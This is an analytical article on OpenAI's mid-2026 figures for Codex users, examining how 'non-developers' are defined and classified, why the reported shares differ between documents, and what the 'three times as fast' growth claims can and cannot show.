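# Non-developers among Codex's five million weekly users: what OpenAI's 2026 figures say and mean

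## What did OpenAI report about who uses Codex?

On 2 June 2026 OpenAI announced that more than 5 million people a week were using Codex, its coding agent. It said that about 20% of them were not software developers and that this group was growing more than three times as fast as the developers. That share amounts to about a million people a week.

OpenAI published these figures in two documents on the same day and followed them with a research paper on 25 June. The documents use different names for non-developers, and the number of people counted depends on which name is used. In July another company presented the June figures as new in a press release.

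### Agents, active users and tokens

OpenAI released Codex in April 2025. At first, people could use it only from the command line, a text window where programmers type instructions to a computer. It is a different product from OpenAI's 2021 model of the same name, which completed lines of code. In its guide for developers, OpenAI describes Codex as a coding agent that writes, explains, reviews and debugs code.

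A chatbot produces a reply, and the user then does whatever comes next. An agent does some of the next part too. The research paper by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), *The Shift to Agentic AI*, describes agentic tools as ones to which people can hand a task of several steps: the system inspects files, runs commands, uses other software, and creates or changes documents and programs along the way. The line is blurry in practice, because ChatGPT can also browse the web and run code, and some people only chat with Codex. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of Codex turns called on at least one outside tool, against 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. (A turn is one request together with the system's work on it.)

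OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) profiles users including Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor at California State University. Codex helps him generate small programs that update assignments, calendars and announcements in Canvas, the software that holds his course pages. He estimates that this saves him four to five hours a week. Inoue is not a software developer by profession, but he uses Codex to produce code, so it is harder than it looks to say who counts as a developer.

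The 5 million figure is a count of weekly active users, which means people who used Codex at least once in a seven-day period. Someone who tried it once counts the same as an engineer who used it all week. Such a count also gives little information about how many users pay or how many return once the novelty fades, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), an article about a later OpenAI total. OpenAI produced the numbers itself, and no auditor has checked them.

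Johnston and colleagues prefer to measure use in output tokens, the small units of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model generates. Codex's share of use is much larger by this measure than by a count of users. Among people on personal plans who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days, fewer than 1% had used Codex, but it produced 16.5% of the group's output tokens. On business and enterprise plans, 17.3% had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of output tokens. Among OpenAI's own workers, Codex produced 99.8% of output tokens.

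So a small minority of OpenAI's customers use Codex, and they use it heavily. Most people who use AI still chat with it, as Axios noted in *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026), its account of the paper. Tokens are also an imperfect measure, because an agent that spends an hour on a wrong approach generates plenty of them.

### Three documents, three purposes

The most quoted sentence comes from a product announcement, *Codex for every role, tool, and workflow* (2026), which names only OpenAI as its author. OpenAI used it to launch six plugins, which are installable packages that connect Codex to other software and give it instructions for a particular line of work. OpenAI also launched Sites, which turns work into a web page that colleagues can open, and annotations, which let users mark the exact part of a document that Codex should change.

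OpenAI gave the user figures in the post's opening paragraph, before turning to its products. It did not explain how it measured them or over what period it measured the growth. It listed the non-developers as "analysts, marketers, operators, designers, researchers, investors, and bankers." Five of those seven occupations correspond to a plugin on sale further down the page (data analytics, creative production, product design, public equity investing and investment banking). OpenAI wrote the sentence to introduce a product range, so it is a poor source for a definition of a non-developer, though this doesn't make the 20% wrong.

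*The Next Era of Knowledge Work*, published the same day, is an eleven-page report, also without named authors. OpenAI filed the accompanying announcement, *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), under Global Affairs, whereas it had filed the product post under Product. In the report, OpenAI argues that factories gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with an electric one, and gained a great deal once they rebuilt the floor around a motor at each machine. It says that offices have computers but have not yet had an equivalent redesign, and that Codex is that redesign.

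The report ends with four recommendations to governments, including public funding for AI training and procurement rules that would let agencies buy AI tools to solve operational problems. OpenAI sells such tools, so the report is advocacy that includes data. Axios received the report before publication and judged, in *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth*, that OpenAI was trying to recast Codex as something closer to an operating system for knowledge work.

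OpenAI stated no method here either, which matters for at least one of the report's other numbers. OpenAI reported that roughly 50% of users run more than one Codex task at once at some point in the day. Axios, writing from its early look, reported more than 60%. Three weeks later, Johnston and colleagues counted only overlaps of more than 30 seconds between separate threads, and found that about a third of users outside OpenAI had run tasks in parallel at some point in a week. Different definitions or different sets of users might explain all of these differences, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without knowing the report's method.

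The paper of 25 June has six authors, all affiliated with OpenAI. Three also hold university posts: David Holtz at Columbia Business School, Prasanna Tambe at Wharton and Aaron Chatterji at Duke. Holtz and Tambe worked on it as paid contractors. The team's stated aim was to provide large-scale evidence on how agentic AI changes the way people work. They compared people on personal plans, people on business and enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own workers. In a companion post, *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI described the purpose as measuring Codex's economic potential "at the frontier", which in practice means among people who have cheap, easy access to it and plenty of encouragement to use it.

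Johnston and colleagues report their sample sizes and print the instructions they gave their automated classifiers, including the one that labels users as developers or not, so outsiders can examine the reasoning but not the underlying data. The paper's main text doesn't include the 5 million or 20% figures. It says weekly users increased more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June, while OpenAI had claimed in the report that they had increased more than sixfold since the desktop app launched in February. Both claims can be true because each gives only a lower bound.

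### "Non-developers" or "knowledge workers"?

Put side by side, the documents' figures for people outside software development look like this:

| Document | Name for the group | Share of Codex users | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product post, 2 June | Non-developers | About 20% | More than 3 times as fast as developers |
| Report, 2 June | Knowledge workers | About 20% | More than 3 times as fast as developers |
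| Report, 2 June | Personal users | More than 5% | More than 4 times as fast as developers |
| Paper and companion post, 25 June | Non-developers, meaning knowledge workers and personal users together | No overall figure | Since August 2025: 137-fold on personal plans, 189-fold on business and enterprise plans, 12-fold inside OpenAI |

Personal users are people who mostly use Codex for things other than work, such as hobbies, household finance or teaching themselves a subject. The report counts them separately from the knowledge workers, so they are in addition to the 20%. Every non-developer belongs to one of these two groups, so non-developers are at least about 25% of users by the report's figures, compared with about 20% in the product post.

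The most likely explanation is that the product post uses the figure for knowledge workers but calls them non-developers. The share and growth rate are the same, and every occupation on the post's list is a kind of paid work. OpenAI has not explained the difference, which is between about 1 million and about 1.25 million people. A reader who takes "non-developers" literally will leave out about 250,000 people who, according to OpenAI, belong to the fastest-growing group.

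OpenAI's report also uses "knowledge worker" in two senses. At the start, the term has its ordinary meaning and covers the roughly 72 million Americans who work mainly with information, including those in software and engineering. A few pages later, the report contrasts knowledge workers with developers. The 20% figure therefore excludes programmers, whom the opening pages include, and the share of Codex users who do knowledge work in the ordinary sense would be far higher.

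In an appendix to their paper, Johnston and colleagues break down Codex users outside OpenAI by type, separately for personal plans and for business and enterprise plans. Their rounded entries add up to about 30% knowledge workers on personal plans and about 26% on business and enterprise plans. Users classed as personal add another 8% and 4%, respectively. Non-developers in the wide sense, which includes both groups, would then be about 30% to 38% of these users, depending on the mix of plans, and knowledge workers alone would be well above 20%.

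The paper does not reconcile these shares with the figures of 2 June. One possible reason for the gap, though this is a guess, is that they cover different periods. The 5 million is a weekly count, whereas much of the paper covers people active over 28 days. A longer window catches more occasional users, who may well be less likely to program. Until OpenAI publishes a weekly breakdown with a stated method, "about 20%" is best read as its early-June figure for knowledge workers, which may be low.

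### A June claim with a July date

On 21 July 2026 Complete.dev (2026), a company that sells coding agents to business teams, issued a press release announcing "new OpenAI data". According to the release, OpenAI had reported "this month" that non-developers made up roughly 20% of Codex's 5 million weekly users and were adopting it three times faster than engineers. But the figures were already seven weeks old. Complete.dev's founder, Adisorn Ratanakovit, said they confirmed the idea on which he had started the company in 2023, that business users would be the larger market for coding agents. The figures do not confirm this, since developers were still by far the largest group of Codex users.

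The July date has some basis, because OpenAI repeated part of the claim that month. On 9 July it launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks that uses Codex technology. In the launch post, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), the company again reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users and added that more than 1 million people were using Codex for work outside software development. One million is 20% of five million, so this part of the claim matches. The post did not repeat the comparison of growth rates, which Complete.dev put first.

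The July wording, "More than 1 million people now use it for work outside software development," could also include a programmer who mostly writes code but occasionally has Codex draft a memo. The 20% in the June report is the share of users OpenAI had classed as knowledge workers. OpenAI may have meant the same million people both times, but the two figures are defined differently.

Complete.dev's phrasing suggests that it was working from a source older than the 9 July post. On the day of the original announcement, The Next Web's *OpenAI is turning Codex from a coding tool into an enterprise work platform* (2026) reported that non-developers were 20% of "Codex's 5 million weekly users" and were adopting it three times faster than "traditional engineers". Complete.dev's press release uses nearly the same words. OpenAI had written "developers" where both have "engineers", and had put "more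 than" before both the 5 million and the multiple of three. The similarity doesn't prove that Complete.dev took its figures from the article, but if it did, that would explain why it restated a June statistic in those terms.

The total was also out of date by the time of the press release. Codex had passed 5 million weekly users at the end of May and reached 6 million on 12 July, according to figures The Next Web gathered from OpenAI executives' posts. The 20% figure applies to the 5 million total and dates from 2 June, before OpenAI launched an agent aimed specifically at office workers.

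## How does OpenAI tell a developer from a non-developer?

OpenAI sorts Codex users by what they ask Codex to do, not by job title. A lawyer who spends a month building an app to track cases will usually count as a developer, while a programmer who spends it on sales reports will usually count as a knowledge worker.

The research paper of 25 June uses this method. OpenAI gave no method with its figures of 2 June, but it is fairly safe to infer that the 20% came from the same one.

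### From a request to a persona

Johnston and colleagues start by classifying single Codex requests. A language model, following a written instruction, reads one request at a time and assigns it one label from a fixed list. Each label consists of a persona (developer, general knowledge worker or personal) and a narrower type. The list has 12 types for developers, such as backend engineer and security engineer; 15 for knowledge workers, such as marketing, legal and policy work, and education; and 11 for personal use, such as travel, shopping and hobbies.

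The team then assigns each user the persona that came up most often in their last 30 days. If two personas tie, the team picks the one with the most recent request.

The published part of the instruction requires "the single best label" and rules out explanations and confidence scores. Each persona has a catch-all type, but the list has no label for a request that is unclear or mixes two kinds of work. A message such as "now fix the second one" must still get one of the listed labels.

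The instruction doesn't define the types either. Under the rule in the main text, a request counts as a developer's if it is for software development, a knowledge worker's if it is for any other work, and personal otherwise. But many of the types on the list are named after occupations. Requests from Taiyo Inoue, the mathematics professor who has Codex write small programs for his course pages, could get either label, because writing programs is software development but education is one of the types of knowledge work. So the label mostly depends on the activity, though hints about the user's job can probably affect it.

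Each request counts once, whether it keeps Codex busy for an hour or is a one-line correction. Johnston and colleagues found that people tend to begin a session with the biggest piece of work and follow it with narrower refinements. Someone who builds one dashboard and then asks for fifteen corrections has sent sixteen developer requests, which outnumber the five requests for memos that came out right the first time.

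A user's persona also doesn't have to match a majority of their requests. Someone who makes four requests about software, three about other work and three about a hobby counts as a developer. The team states no minimum number of requests, so a person who tried Codex once seems to get a persona from that single attempt.

The method counts people, so its results are not comparable with figures that count requests. According to The New Indian Express' *OpenAI Codex usage in India surges 27-fold since start of 2026*, more than a quarter of Codex requests in India were for something other than coding. Developers alone could produce such a share. If each developer sent one non-coding request for every three coding requests, a quarter of all requests would be non-coding.

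### Did the same method produce the 20%?

The wording of the 2 June report is the best evidence that OpenAI used the paper's classifier for it. In it, OpenAI wrote that personal users were active in "hobbies and creative work, education and self-learning, personal finance, and entertainment." Those match four of the classifier's 11 personal types almost word for word, and a chart in the paper's appendix lists them in the same order. The report's description of knowledge workers (product and project management, design, research and academia) fits the classifier's list just as well. OpenAI is therefore very unlikely to have used a different set of labels three weeks before the paper. The period the 20% covers and the exact version of the classifier remain unknown.

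The product post matches the classifier's labels less closely. It lists investors and bankers among OpenAI's non-developers, but the classifier has no label for either. The nearest label is finance and accounting, which covers about 1% of users in the paper's chart.

### Three users and where they land

The tallies in this table are invented, but the method is the one in the paper.

| User | Requests over 30 days | Persona | Part of the 20%? |
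|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | 12 to build and fix dashboards, 6 for memos | Developer | No |
| Software engineer | 5 for code, 9 for budget reports and sales slides | Knowledge worker | Yes |
| Student | 4 for a programming assignment, 6 for an essay, 6 about learning the guitar (including the latest) | Personal | Only if the 20% includes personal users |

The product manager is not a software developer by profession, so leaving this person out of the non-developer count makes the 20% lower than a count by job would be. If the classifier treats the dashboards as product management, though, the manager stays in. Counting the engineer as a non-developer raises the figure. Documents about software are harder to classify, because an engineer's technical plan might well be labeled "engineering leader", which is one of the developer types.

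A tie-break decides the student's category. If the last request had been about the essay, the student would have counted as a knowledge worker and raised the 20%, despite having no job. With more programming assignments that month, the same student would have counted as a developer, so students can be classified under all three personas in a term.

Cases like the product manager's are not rare. OpenAI's 2 June report celebrated the product manager who builds a dashboard instead of commissioning it, the researcher who writes her own script to clean a dataset, and the designer who ships a prototype without a developer. If these people mostly use Codex to build things, the method counts them as developers and leaves them out of the statistic OpenAI used to show that Codex had spread beyond developers.

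How often this happens probably varies a lot by occupation. In OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, an August 2026 bulletin on its business customers, coding made up almost 60% of the messages that design staff sent to agents. A designer with that mix of requests would count as a developer, though a few designers who build a lot could have sent many of the coding messages. In OpenAI's own business functions, by contrast, OpenAI put engineering and coding at a little over a quarter of the work staff did with Codex, and someone with that mix would still count as a knowledge worker.

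OpenAI's personas are based on what people mostly do, not on their job titles, so its group of knowledge workers includes a student who mostly writes essays but excludes an office worker who mostly builds software. News coverage has tended to treat the personas as jobs. Axios put "office workers" in its headline, and the July press release, Complete.dev's *Business Users Are Now the Fastest-Growing Users of AI Coding Agents* (2026), compared non-developers with "engineers".

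### How well has OpenAI tested the classifier?

Johnston and colleagues report one check in a footnote. They compared personas with job titles in personnel records for a small sample of employees. Over 90% of engineers were classified as developers, and more than 90% of sales employees were classified as knowledge workers. The team called this strong agreement but did not give the sample size.

The check showed that the classifier was not badly broken, but engineers and salespeople are about the easiest pair to tell apart in a software company. The team gave no results for analysts, product managers or designers, whose work often mixes development with other tasks. This gap matters because product and project management is the largest group of knowledge workers on business and enterprise plans.

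Checking personas against job titles also doesn't fully match the method. If an engineer spent the month on budget reports, "knowledge worker" is the correct persona, but it counts as an error in this check. The check therefore measures how often job and activity coincide for two kinds of employee. A more direct test would have people read and label a sample of requests. That test is hard to run on customers' requests because the team built its system so that researchers would not read the underlying messages, which protects users' privacy.

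Outside users are yet another population, including students, freelancers and shop owners who want a website. Many of them have no job title that would show whether they are developers. A job title also can't confirm that someone is a personal user, so there is no published test of that persona.

Even 90% agreement can leave a large error in the count of a much smaller group. Suppose that 80 of 100 users are engineers by job and 20 are not, and that a tenth of each group gets the other group's persona. OpenAI would then count eight engineers as knowledge workers and two non-engineers as engineers. Its total would be 26 knowledge workers, including the eight engineers.

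Now suppose that 40% of the 20 non-engineers mostly build software. The test on sales staff doesn't rule this out for product managers or designers. The non-developer count would lose those eight people and gain eight engineers, so the total would return to 20 and look right even though 40% of the people in it were engineers. The published evidence doesn't show whether the 20% is higher or lower than the share of Codex users who work outside software.

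### What the paper's own breakdown adds up to

The 30% to 38% of outside users who are non-developers is a sum of many small entries, because Johnston and colleagues list each narrower type separately in their appendix. The largest types are these:

| Group | Business and enterprise plans | Personal plans |
|---|---|---|
| **All developers** | **about 68%** | **about 59%** |
| Full-stack engineers | 18% | 21% |
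| DevOps and site reliability | 11% | 5% |
| Backend engineers | 10% | 5% |
| **All knowledge workers** | **about 26%** | **about 30%** |
| Product and project management | 7% | 4% |
| Education, including students | 2% | 7% |
| Data analysis and business operations | 3% | 2% |
| Design and research | 2% | 3% |
| Marketing | 2% | 3% |
| **All personal users** | **about 4%** | **about 8%** |
| Hobbies and creative projects | 0.8% | 2% |
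| **All non-developers** | **about 30%** | **about 38%** |

(The table leaves out the smaller types, but the totals include them.)

Education is by far the largest type of knowledge work on personal plans, making up nearly a quarter of knowledge workers. The category includes both students and academics, so an unknown share of OpenAI's "knowledge workers" have not yet started work. Finance, law, sales and recruiting each make up about 1% or less on either kind of plan.

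The largest type is the full-stack engineer, a programmer who builds both the part of an application that users see and the part that runs behind it. A person with no training who asks Codex for a complete app would fit that label better than most of the others. If so, some of the 21% on personal plans are not engineers in the usual sense, though this is a guess.

### Why 20% in one place and 30% to 38% in another?

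Including personal users explains only part of the gap. It raises the 2 June figure from 20% to about 25%, but in the paper's breakdown, knowledge workers alone exceed that share on both kinds of plan.

OpenAI may also group the two personas differently from one count to another. Johnston and colleagues mention that personal users are kept separate in their chart "rather than being grouped into General Knowledge Worker", which suggests that other OpenAI counts combine them. The 20% seems unlikely to include personal users, because the 2 June report gives the two groups separate shares. If it did include them, the gap to be explained would be larger.

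Rounding does not explain the gap. The chart gives shares below 1% to one decimal place and larger ones as whole numbers, so an entry of 1% means a share between 1% and 1.5%. Even if the team had rounded every other entry up as far as the rules allow, knowledge workers would still make up about 23% on business and enterprise plans and 26% on personal ones.

The team left any type with under 0.3% of accounts out of the chart. The four missing types are travel, shopping, health and fitness, and local life. All four are personal, so adding them would raise the non-developer share rather than lower it, by up to about one percentage point.

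Growth between the two counts could explain a little of the difference. The paper's data run to 11 June, and knowledge workers were the faster-growing group. But Codex gained about a million weekly users in the six weeks after the end of May, so perhaps a quarter of a million by 11 June. Moving from 20% to 26% by then would have taken more than 350,000 additional knowledge workers, which exceeds that total gain. Growth would explain more if the 20% came from data that were already some weeks old on 2 June, but OpenAI has not said when it collected them.

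A stronger candidate explanation is the length of the window, which is one week for the 5 million figure and 28 days for much of the paper. Take 100 people who used Codex in the past 28 days, 28 of them knowledge workers. Suppose that half of the other 72 use it in a given week, but only about a third of the knowledge workers do. That week's users would then include 36 from the larger group and about nine knowledge workers, who would make up 20% of the total. A difference in habits that large is easy to believe when one group uses Codex for its main work and the other for occasional jobs, but OpenAI has published no figures that would confirm it.

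The count of non-developers may also depend on how the team tallied labels. In the main text, the team compares the three personas, but the chart shows narrower types, and the accompanying note mentions only each user's most frequent label. Suppose a user makes four requests about product management, three about frontend code and three about backend code. Tallying by persona makes this user a developer, by six requests to four, but tallying by type makes them a knowledge worker, because product management is their most frequent label. A user whose office work is spread over many types could instead be a knowledge worker by persona and a developer by type, so the effect on the total is uncertain.

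The 20% can still be correct as a weekly count of knowledge workers, but it is a poor estimate of the share of people who use Codex mainly for something other than software over a month. The paper's 30% to 38% is a better estimate of that share. OpenAI's regular public data don't update these figures. The October 2026 release of OpenAI Signals draws on a million messages a month from personal plans but excludes Codex, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*.

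### Counting by job title instead

Johnston and colleagues did sort some users by occupation, using a separate classifier that runs on gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. It uses only a person's job title to predict their department, their seniority, whether they manage people, and which of 24 job classes they belong to.

The method needs job titles, so outside OpenAI the team applied it only to business customers with good records. At the median firm in that set, the team had titles for 84.2% of workers. The sample excludes everyone on a personal plan, including hobbyists, most students, and anyone who pays for Codex privately and uses it at work.

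Some common job titles, such as "associate" and "manager", indicate a rank but not an occupation, so the team moved them into an "unknown" category. As a check, it listed the most frequent titles in each class. Most look sensible, but the security class includes both chief information security officers and senior asset protection managers, who usually work to prevent theft from shops.

The job-title classes also divide technical workers differently from the personas. The list of personas counts data engineers and machine-learning engineers as developers, while the job-title scheme puts both among the most common titles for "data and analytics practitioners", a class separate from engineering. People who do the same work could therefore be developers in one part of the paper and outside engineering in another.

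The team used these classes to compare how far people in different occupations had moved from ChatGPT to Codex. It did not use them to work out what share of Codex users are engineers, or to check the personas of users at outside firms, although it had both a class and a persona for some people.

In August, three members of the team used job titles again in *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1,764 organizations six months after each adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large customers. The paper had each person's title from only one point in time, so it could not track someone who moved from analysis into engineering. It included people without a usable title in the totals but could not assign them to an occupation. ChatGPT accounted for the overwhelming majority of the product's use, so the results reveal little about Codex. Neither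 team published a headcount of Codex users by job, though many readers will take the 20% to be one.

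## What does "more than three times as fast" amount to?

The phrase compares two percentage growth rates. If the number of developers using Codex rises by 10% over some period, the number of non-developers rises by more than 30%. OpenAI did not publish either rate, or the period they cover, on 2 June.

Non-developers start from a much smaller number, so 30% growth among them can add fewer people than 10% growth among developers. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show which group accounts for most of the new users.

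### A ratio without dates

The ratio depends on the period measured, because growth compounds. If the number of developers grows by 10% a month and the number of non-developers by 30%, non-developers grow three times as fast over one month. Over a year at the same rates, the number of developers grows by 214% and the number of non-developers by about 2,230%, more than ten times as much.

On the front page of its report, OpenAI wrote that knowledge workers "are now adopting Codex" more than three times faster than developers. The word "now" is its only hint about the period compared, and it could mean the previous week or the previous four months.

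Another possible reading, that non-developers added three times as many people as developers, can't be true of the whole period since February. Codex had at most about 830,000 weekly users in February (a sixth of 5 million) and gained more than 4 million by June. Even if all 1.25 million knowledge workers and personal users were new, developers must have made up nearly 3 million of that gain.

The number of Codex users can grow three times as fast among non-developers as among engineers even when a non-developer is less likely than an engineer to start using it. Suppose a firm has 100 engineers, 50 of whom use Codex, and 1,000 other staff, 10 of whom do. If the number of users grows by 10% among the engineers and 30% among the other staff, five more engineers (5% of all engineers) and three more of the other staff (0.3% of that group) start using it. Press accounts that describe non-developers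 as adopting Codex three times faster than engineers, such as The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex*, make it sound as if an accountant is three times as likely as an engineer to start using it.

The ratio also doesn't measure how fast Codex was growing overall, and that growth had slowed by the time OpenAI published it. Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* reports that Codex went from 3 million to 4 million weekly users in two weeks in April. That is about 15% a week. The next million took until the end of May, or about 4% a week. If the June ratios applied to that later period, developers were growing by roughly 2.6% a week, knowledge workers by 8% and personal users by 10%.

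### Who supplies the new users?

In the simplest version, 4 million developers grow by 10% and 1 million non-developers by 30%. Developers add 400,000 people and non-developers add 300,000. Separating out personal users, who were growing more than four times as fast as developers, changes the result somewhat:

| Group | Users in early June | Assumed growth | New users | Share of new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
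| Developers | 3.75 million | 10% | 375,000 | 48% |
| Knowledge workers | 1 million | 30% | 300,000 | 39% |
| Personal users | 0.25 million | 40% | 100,000 | 13% |

The 10% growth rate for developers is invented, but over a short period any other rate would give the same shares in the last column, as long as the ratios stay at three and four.

On these figures, non-developers in the wide sense account for about 52% of new users, a bare majority. The Axios headline, "Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth", is harder to defend. Knowledge workers account for about 39% of new users, fewer than developers, and some of them are students. But their share of the growth is about twice their 20% share of users, so the headline is fair if "drive" means "contribute disproportionately to". OpenAI's companion post was more careful and noted that developers were still the largest group.

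OpenAI wrote "more than" three times, so knowledge workers' true contribution could be larger. They would add as many new users as developers if they grew 3.75 times as fast. At about 4.75 times, they would add more than half of all new users, assuming personal users still grew four times as fast as developers.

The result is also sensitive to the starting shares. In the breakdown by Johnston and colleagues, which covers a period longer than a week, non-developers make up 30% to 38% of users. With those shares and the same ratios, knowledge workers would supply about half of new users, and all non-developers would supply 58% on business and enterprise plans and 67% on personal ones. This calculation combines two counts that may not be comparable, but it shows that the headline could be right if the 20% figure is too low.

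Faster growth among non-developers also reduces developers' share of users, even when the number of developers is rising. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) says the developer share has "fallen off". In the example above, that share falls from 75% to about 71% even though Codex gains 375,000 developers.

### Could the ratio last?

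Suppose the ratio applies to steady compound growth, where each period's growth builds on the last. Non-developers would then double three times in the time developers take to double once. While developers grew from 4 million to 8 million, non-developers would grow from 1 million to 2, 4 and then 8 million. The two groups would then be equal, and Codex would have 16 million weekly users. At the pace of May 2026, that would take about half a year.

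Later totals are not a reliable test of this projection. The Next Web reported that the 10 million weekly users OpenAI announced in July covered both Codex and ChatGPT Work. Some office workers who would have joined Codex may have gone to the newer product instead.

If the same ratio held in earlier months, the number of non-developers would fall to an eighth each time we went back to half as many developers. February's total of about 830,000 weekly users would then have included about 825,000 developers and only about 9,000 non-developers, or 1% of the total. The number of non-developers would have multiplied by about 114 in four months.

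A share that low is possible for a tool made for programmers, but it fits poorly with the figures OpenAI published later that month.

### Growth since August 2025

Johnston and colleagues chart the numbers of developers and non-developers from 1 August 2025 to early June 2026. They set each group's first value to 1, so the lines show its size as a multiple of its starting number. OpenAI repeated the results for non-developers in its companion post and described this group as weekly users, but the paper's chart counts people active in the previous 28 days.

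OpenAI's text doesn't state the matching figures for developers. Secondhand accounts put them at about 61-fold on personal plans, 85-fold on business and enterprise plans, and 4-fold among OpenAI's staff. On those numbers, the comparison looks like this:

| Users | Non-developers | Developers (secondhand) | Ratio of the multiples | Ratio of compound rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal plans | 137-fold | About 61-fold | 2.2 | 1.2 |
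| Business and enterprise plans | 189-fold | About 85-fold | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI staff | 12-fold | About 4-fold | 3.0 | 1.8 |

The last column compares how many times each group doubled. Non-developers on personal plans grew 137-fold, which takes about 7.1 doublings, and developers grew 61-fold, which takes about 5.9, so the non-developers doubled 1.2 times as often. They grew by about 61% a month and developers by about 49%, which is far less than a threefold difference.

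This conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures for developers. If the true multiples outside OpenAI were half as large, non-developers would still have grown only about 1.4 times as fast as developers. For the compound growth rate of non-developers to be three times that of developers over the whole ten months, the number of developers could have grown only five- or sixfold.

The non-developer figures alone are also evidence against the 1% estimate for February. If the number of non-developers had grown 114-fold between February and June, nearly all of the growth since August would have come in those four months. Total growth since August was 137-fold or 189-fold, which leaves only 20% to 65% for the six months before February.

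The secondhand figures for developers allow a rough estimate of non-developers' share of users in August 2025. Dividing each group's 2 June share (25% for users outside software development) by its growth since August gives a non-developer share of about 13%. The paper's larger June shares give about 17% on business and enterprise plans and 22% on personal ones. A drop from any of these estimates to 1% by February would be very odd.

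The threefold figure therefore probably describes a recent period. OpenAI may have compared each group's total percentage growth since the desktop app launched, rather than compound rates. The number of developers would then have multiplied by about five, knowledge workers by 13 and personal users by 17. Non-developers would have made up about 11% of users in February, close to the 13% estimated for the previous August. Their share would have barely changed for six months, then more than doubled in the next four. This is a guess, but it fits the published numbers much better than a constant threefold compound rate does.

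Figures from August 2026 also suggest that the gap widened after February. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that weekly Codex users at the company's enterprise customers had grown 108-fold in legal, 41-fold in both sales and recruiting, 26-fold in marketing and 5-fold in engineering since February. Measured in doublings, the four functions other than engineering grew between two and three times as fast as engineering, compared with 1.2 times for non-developers as a whole since August 2025.

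OpenAI published no starting numbers for these functions, and some were probably tiny. Legal and policy work was the main use for 0.6% of Codex users on business and enterprise plans in the paper's June breakdown. If, for example, 100 lawyers and 10,000 engineers had used Codex in February, 108-fold growth would have added 10,700 lawyers, while fivefold growth would have added 40,000 engineers. OpenAI also chose which functions to list, so the four may not be typical of work outside engineering.

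### What happened to users who had already left?

The growth since August 2025 has another problem. Johnston and colleagues labelled each user from requests made in the 30 days before 11 June 2026 and applied that label to the whole period. Someone who used Codex in August 2025 but quit in December has no label and can't appear in either line. The starting numbers therefore seem to include only August users who were still active ten months later.

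Leaving out people who quit makes growth look faster for both groups, and it distorts the comparison if a larger share of one group quits. Suppose 100 developers and 100 non-developers used Codex in August, and each group had grown to 2,000 by June. If only 50 of the original developers and 20 of the original non-developers were still active, the chart would start from 50 and 20. Developers would appear to have grown 40-fold and non-developers 100-fold, although both groups had grown 20-fold.

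For this effect to explain the whole gap outside OpenAI, developers who used Codex in August would have to have been about 2.2 times as likely to stay as non-developers. That is a big difference, but conceivable for a product still built around programming. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since the few non-developers who used Codex that early may have been unusually committed. The paper doesn't report how many users of each type stayed.

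The figures for OpenAI's own staff give some reason to take the problem seriously. According to The Next Web, the share of employees using Codex rose from roughly 40% in August 2025 to nearly 98%. If the workforce had stayed the same size, the total number of users could have grown only about 2.5-fold, yet the chart's groups reportedly grew 4-fold and 12-fold. Hiring could explain the difference, but so could a starting count that leaves out former employees.

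Because the labels are fixed, a user who wrote code in August but mostly drafted reports by June counts as a non-developer for the whole period. Such users add nothing to the growth in non-developers, even though they are part of the shift to other kinds of work. Likewise, a marketer who moved from writing memos to building apps counts as a developer throughout.

However, the team let account types change over time. When someone moved from a personal plan to one paid for by an employer, the business and enterprise line gained a user who wasn't new to Codex. Some of the 189-fold growth may come from such moves.

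The starting numbers are also small. If the 1.25 million non-developers of early June had grown between 137-fold and 189-fold, there would have been only about 7,000 to 9,000 of them the previous August. The team's 3% sample would have included about 200 to 270 of those people. A 28-day count would be somewhat higher than this weekly one, but the starting sample probably still had only a few hundred non-developers, so a few dozen more or fewer would noticeably change the multiples.

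### Can anything grow by 110% a week?

The highest growth rates OpenAI reported are for tasks. In its 2 June report, it said the fastest-growing uses of Codex among knowledge workers were data analysis, up 110% week over week; research, up 37%; and knowledge artifacts (such as reports, contracts, images and spreadsheets), up 36%. It didn't say which weeks it compared, or whether it counted users, requests or output.

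A weekly rise of 110% multiplies use by 2.1, so ten such weeks in a row would multiply it by about 1,700. If the rate refers to users, and only 1% of knowledge workers had used Codex for data analysis in the first week, all of them would be using it for that within seven weeks. Even the slower rates can't last long, since ten weeks of growth would multiply research by about 23 at 37% a week and knowledge artifacts by about 22 at 36% a week.

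New users can't account for much of the 110% jump either, if the number of knowledge workers was growing by about 8% a week. Most of it must have come from people who already used Codex, or from a few very large jobs. OpenAI noted that data labelling (attaching categories to records) made up most of the data analysis and was the fastest-growing task. People often label thousands of records at once. If OpenAI counted requests or output, a few big labelling projects could have doubled the total in a week and then ended.

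Axios repeated all three rates without comment. Constellation Research noted that they were week-over-week gains and advised using them only "directionally". The rates are reasonable evidence that data analysis was growing quickly in late May, but they can't support a forecast for the summer.

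## How did a coding agent come to be used by people who do not write software?

Codex could do office work long before OpenAI sold it for that purpose. Reports, spreadsheets and customer records are files, and an agent that writes and runs small programs can clean, convert, merge and check them. But OpenAI had designed the rest of the product for programmers, so people who had never programmed had trouble using that ability.

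OpenAI removed many of these barriers between February and July 2026, while the number of weekly users rose from under a million to several million. The timing suggests that easier access helped, but it doesn't show which change brought non-developers in or whether they would have come anyway.

### From a request to a finished spreadsheet

Modern Excel, Word and PowerPoint files are compressed bundles of structured text, so a program can read and change them without opening Microsoft's software. Working on a bookkeeper's files takes much the same steps as working on a programmer's: opening them, running something on them, seeing what went wrong and saving a new version.

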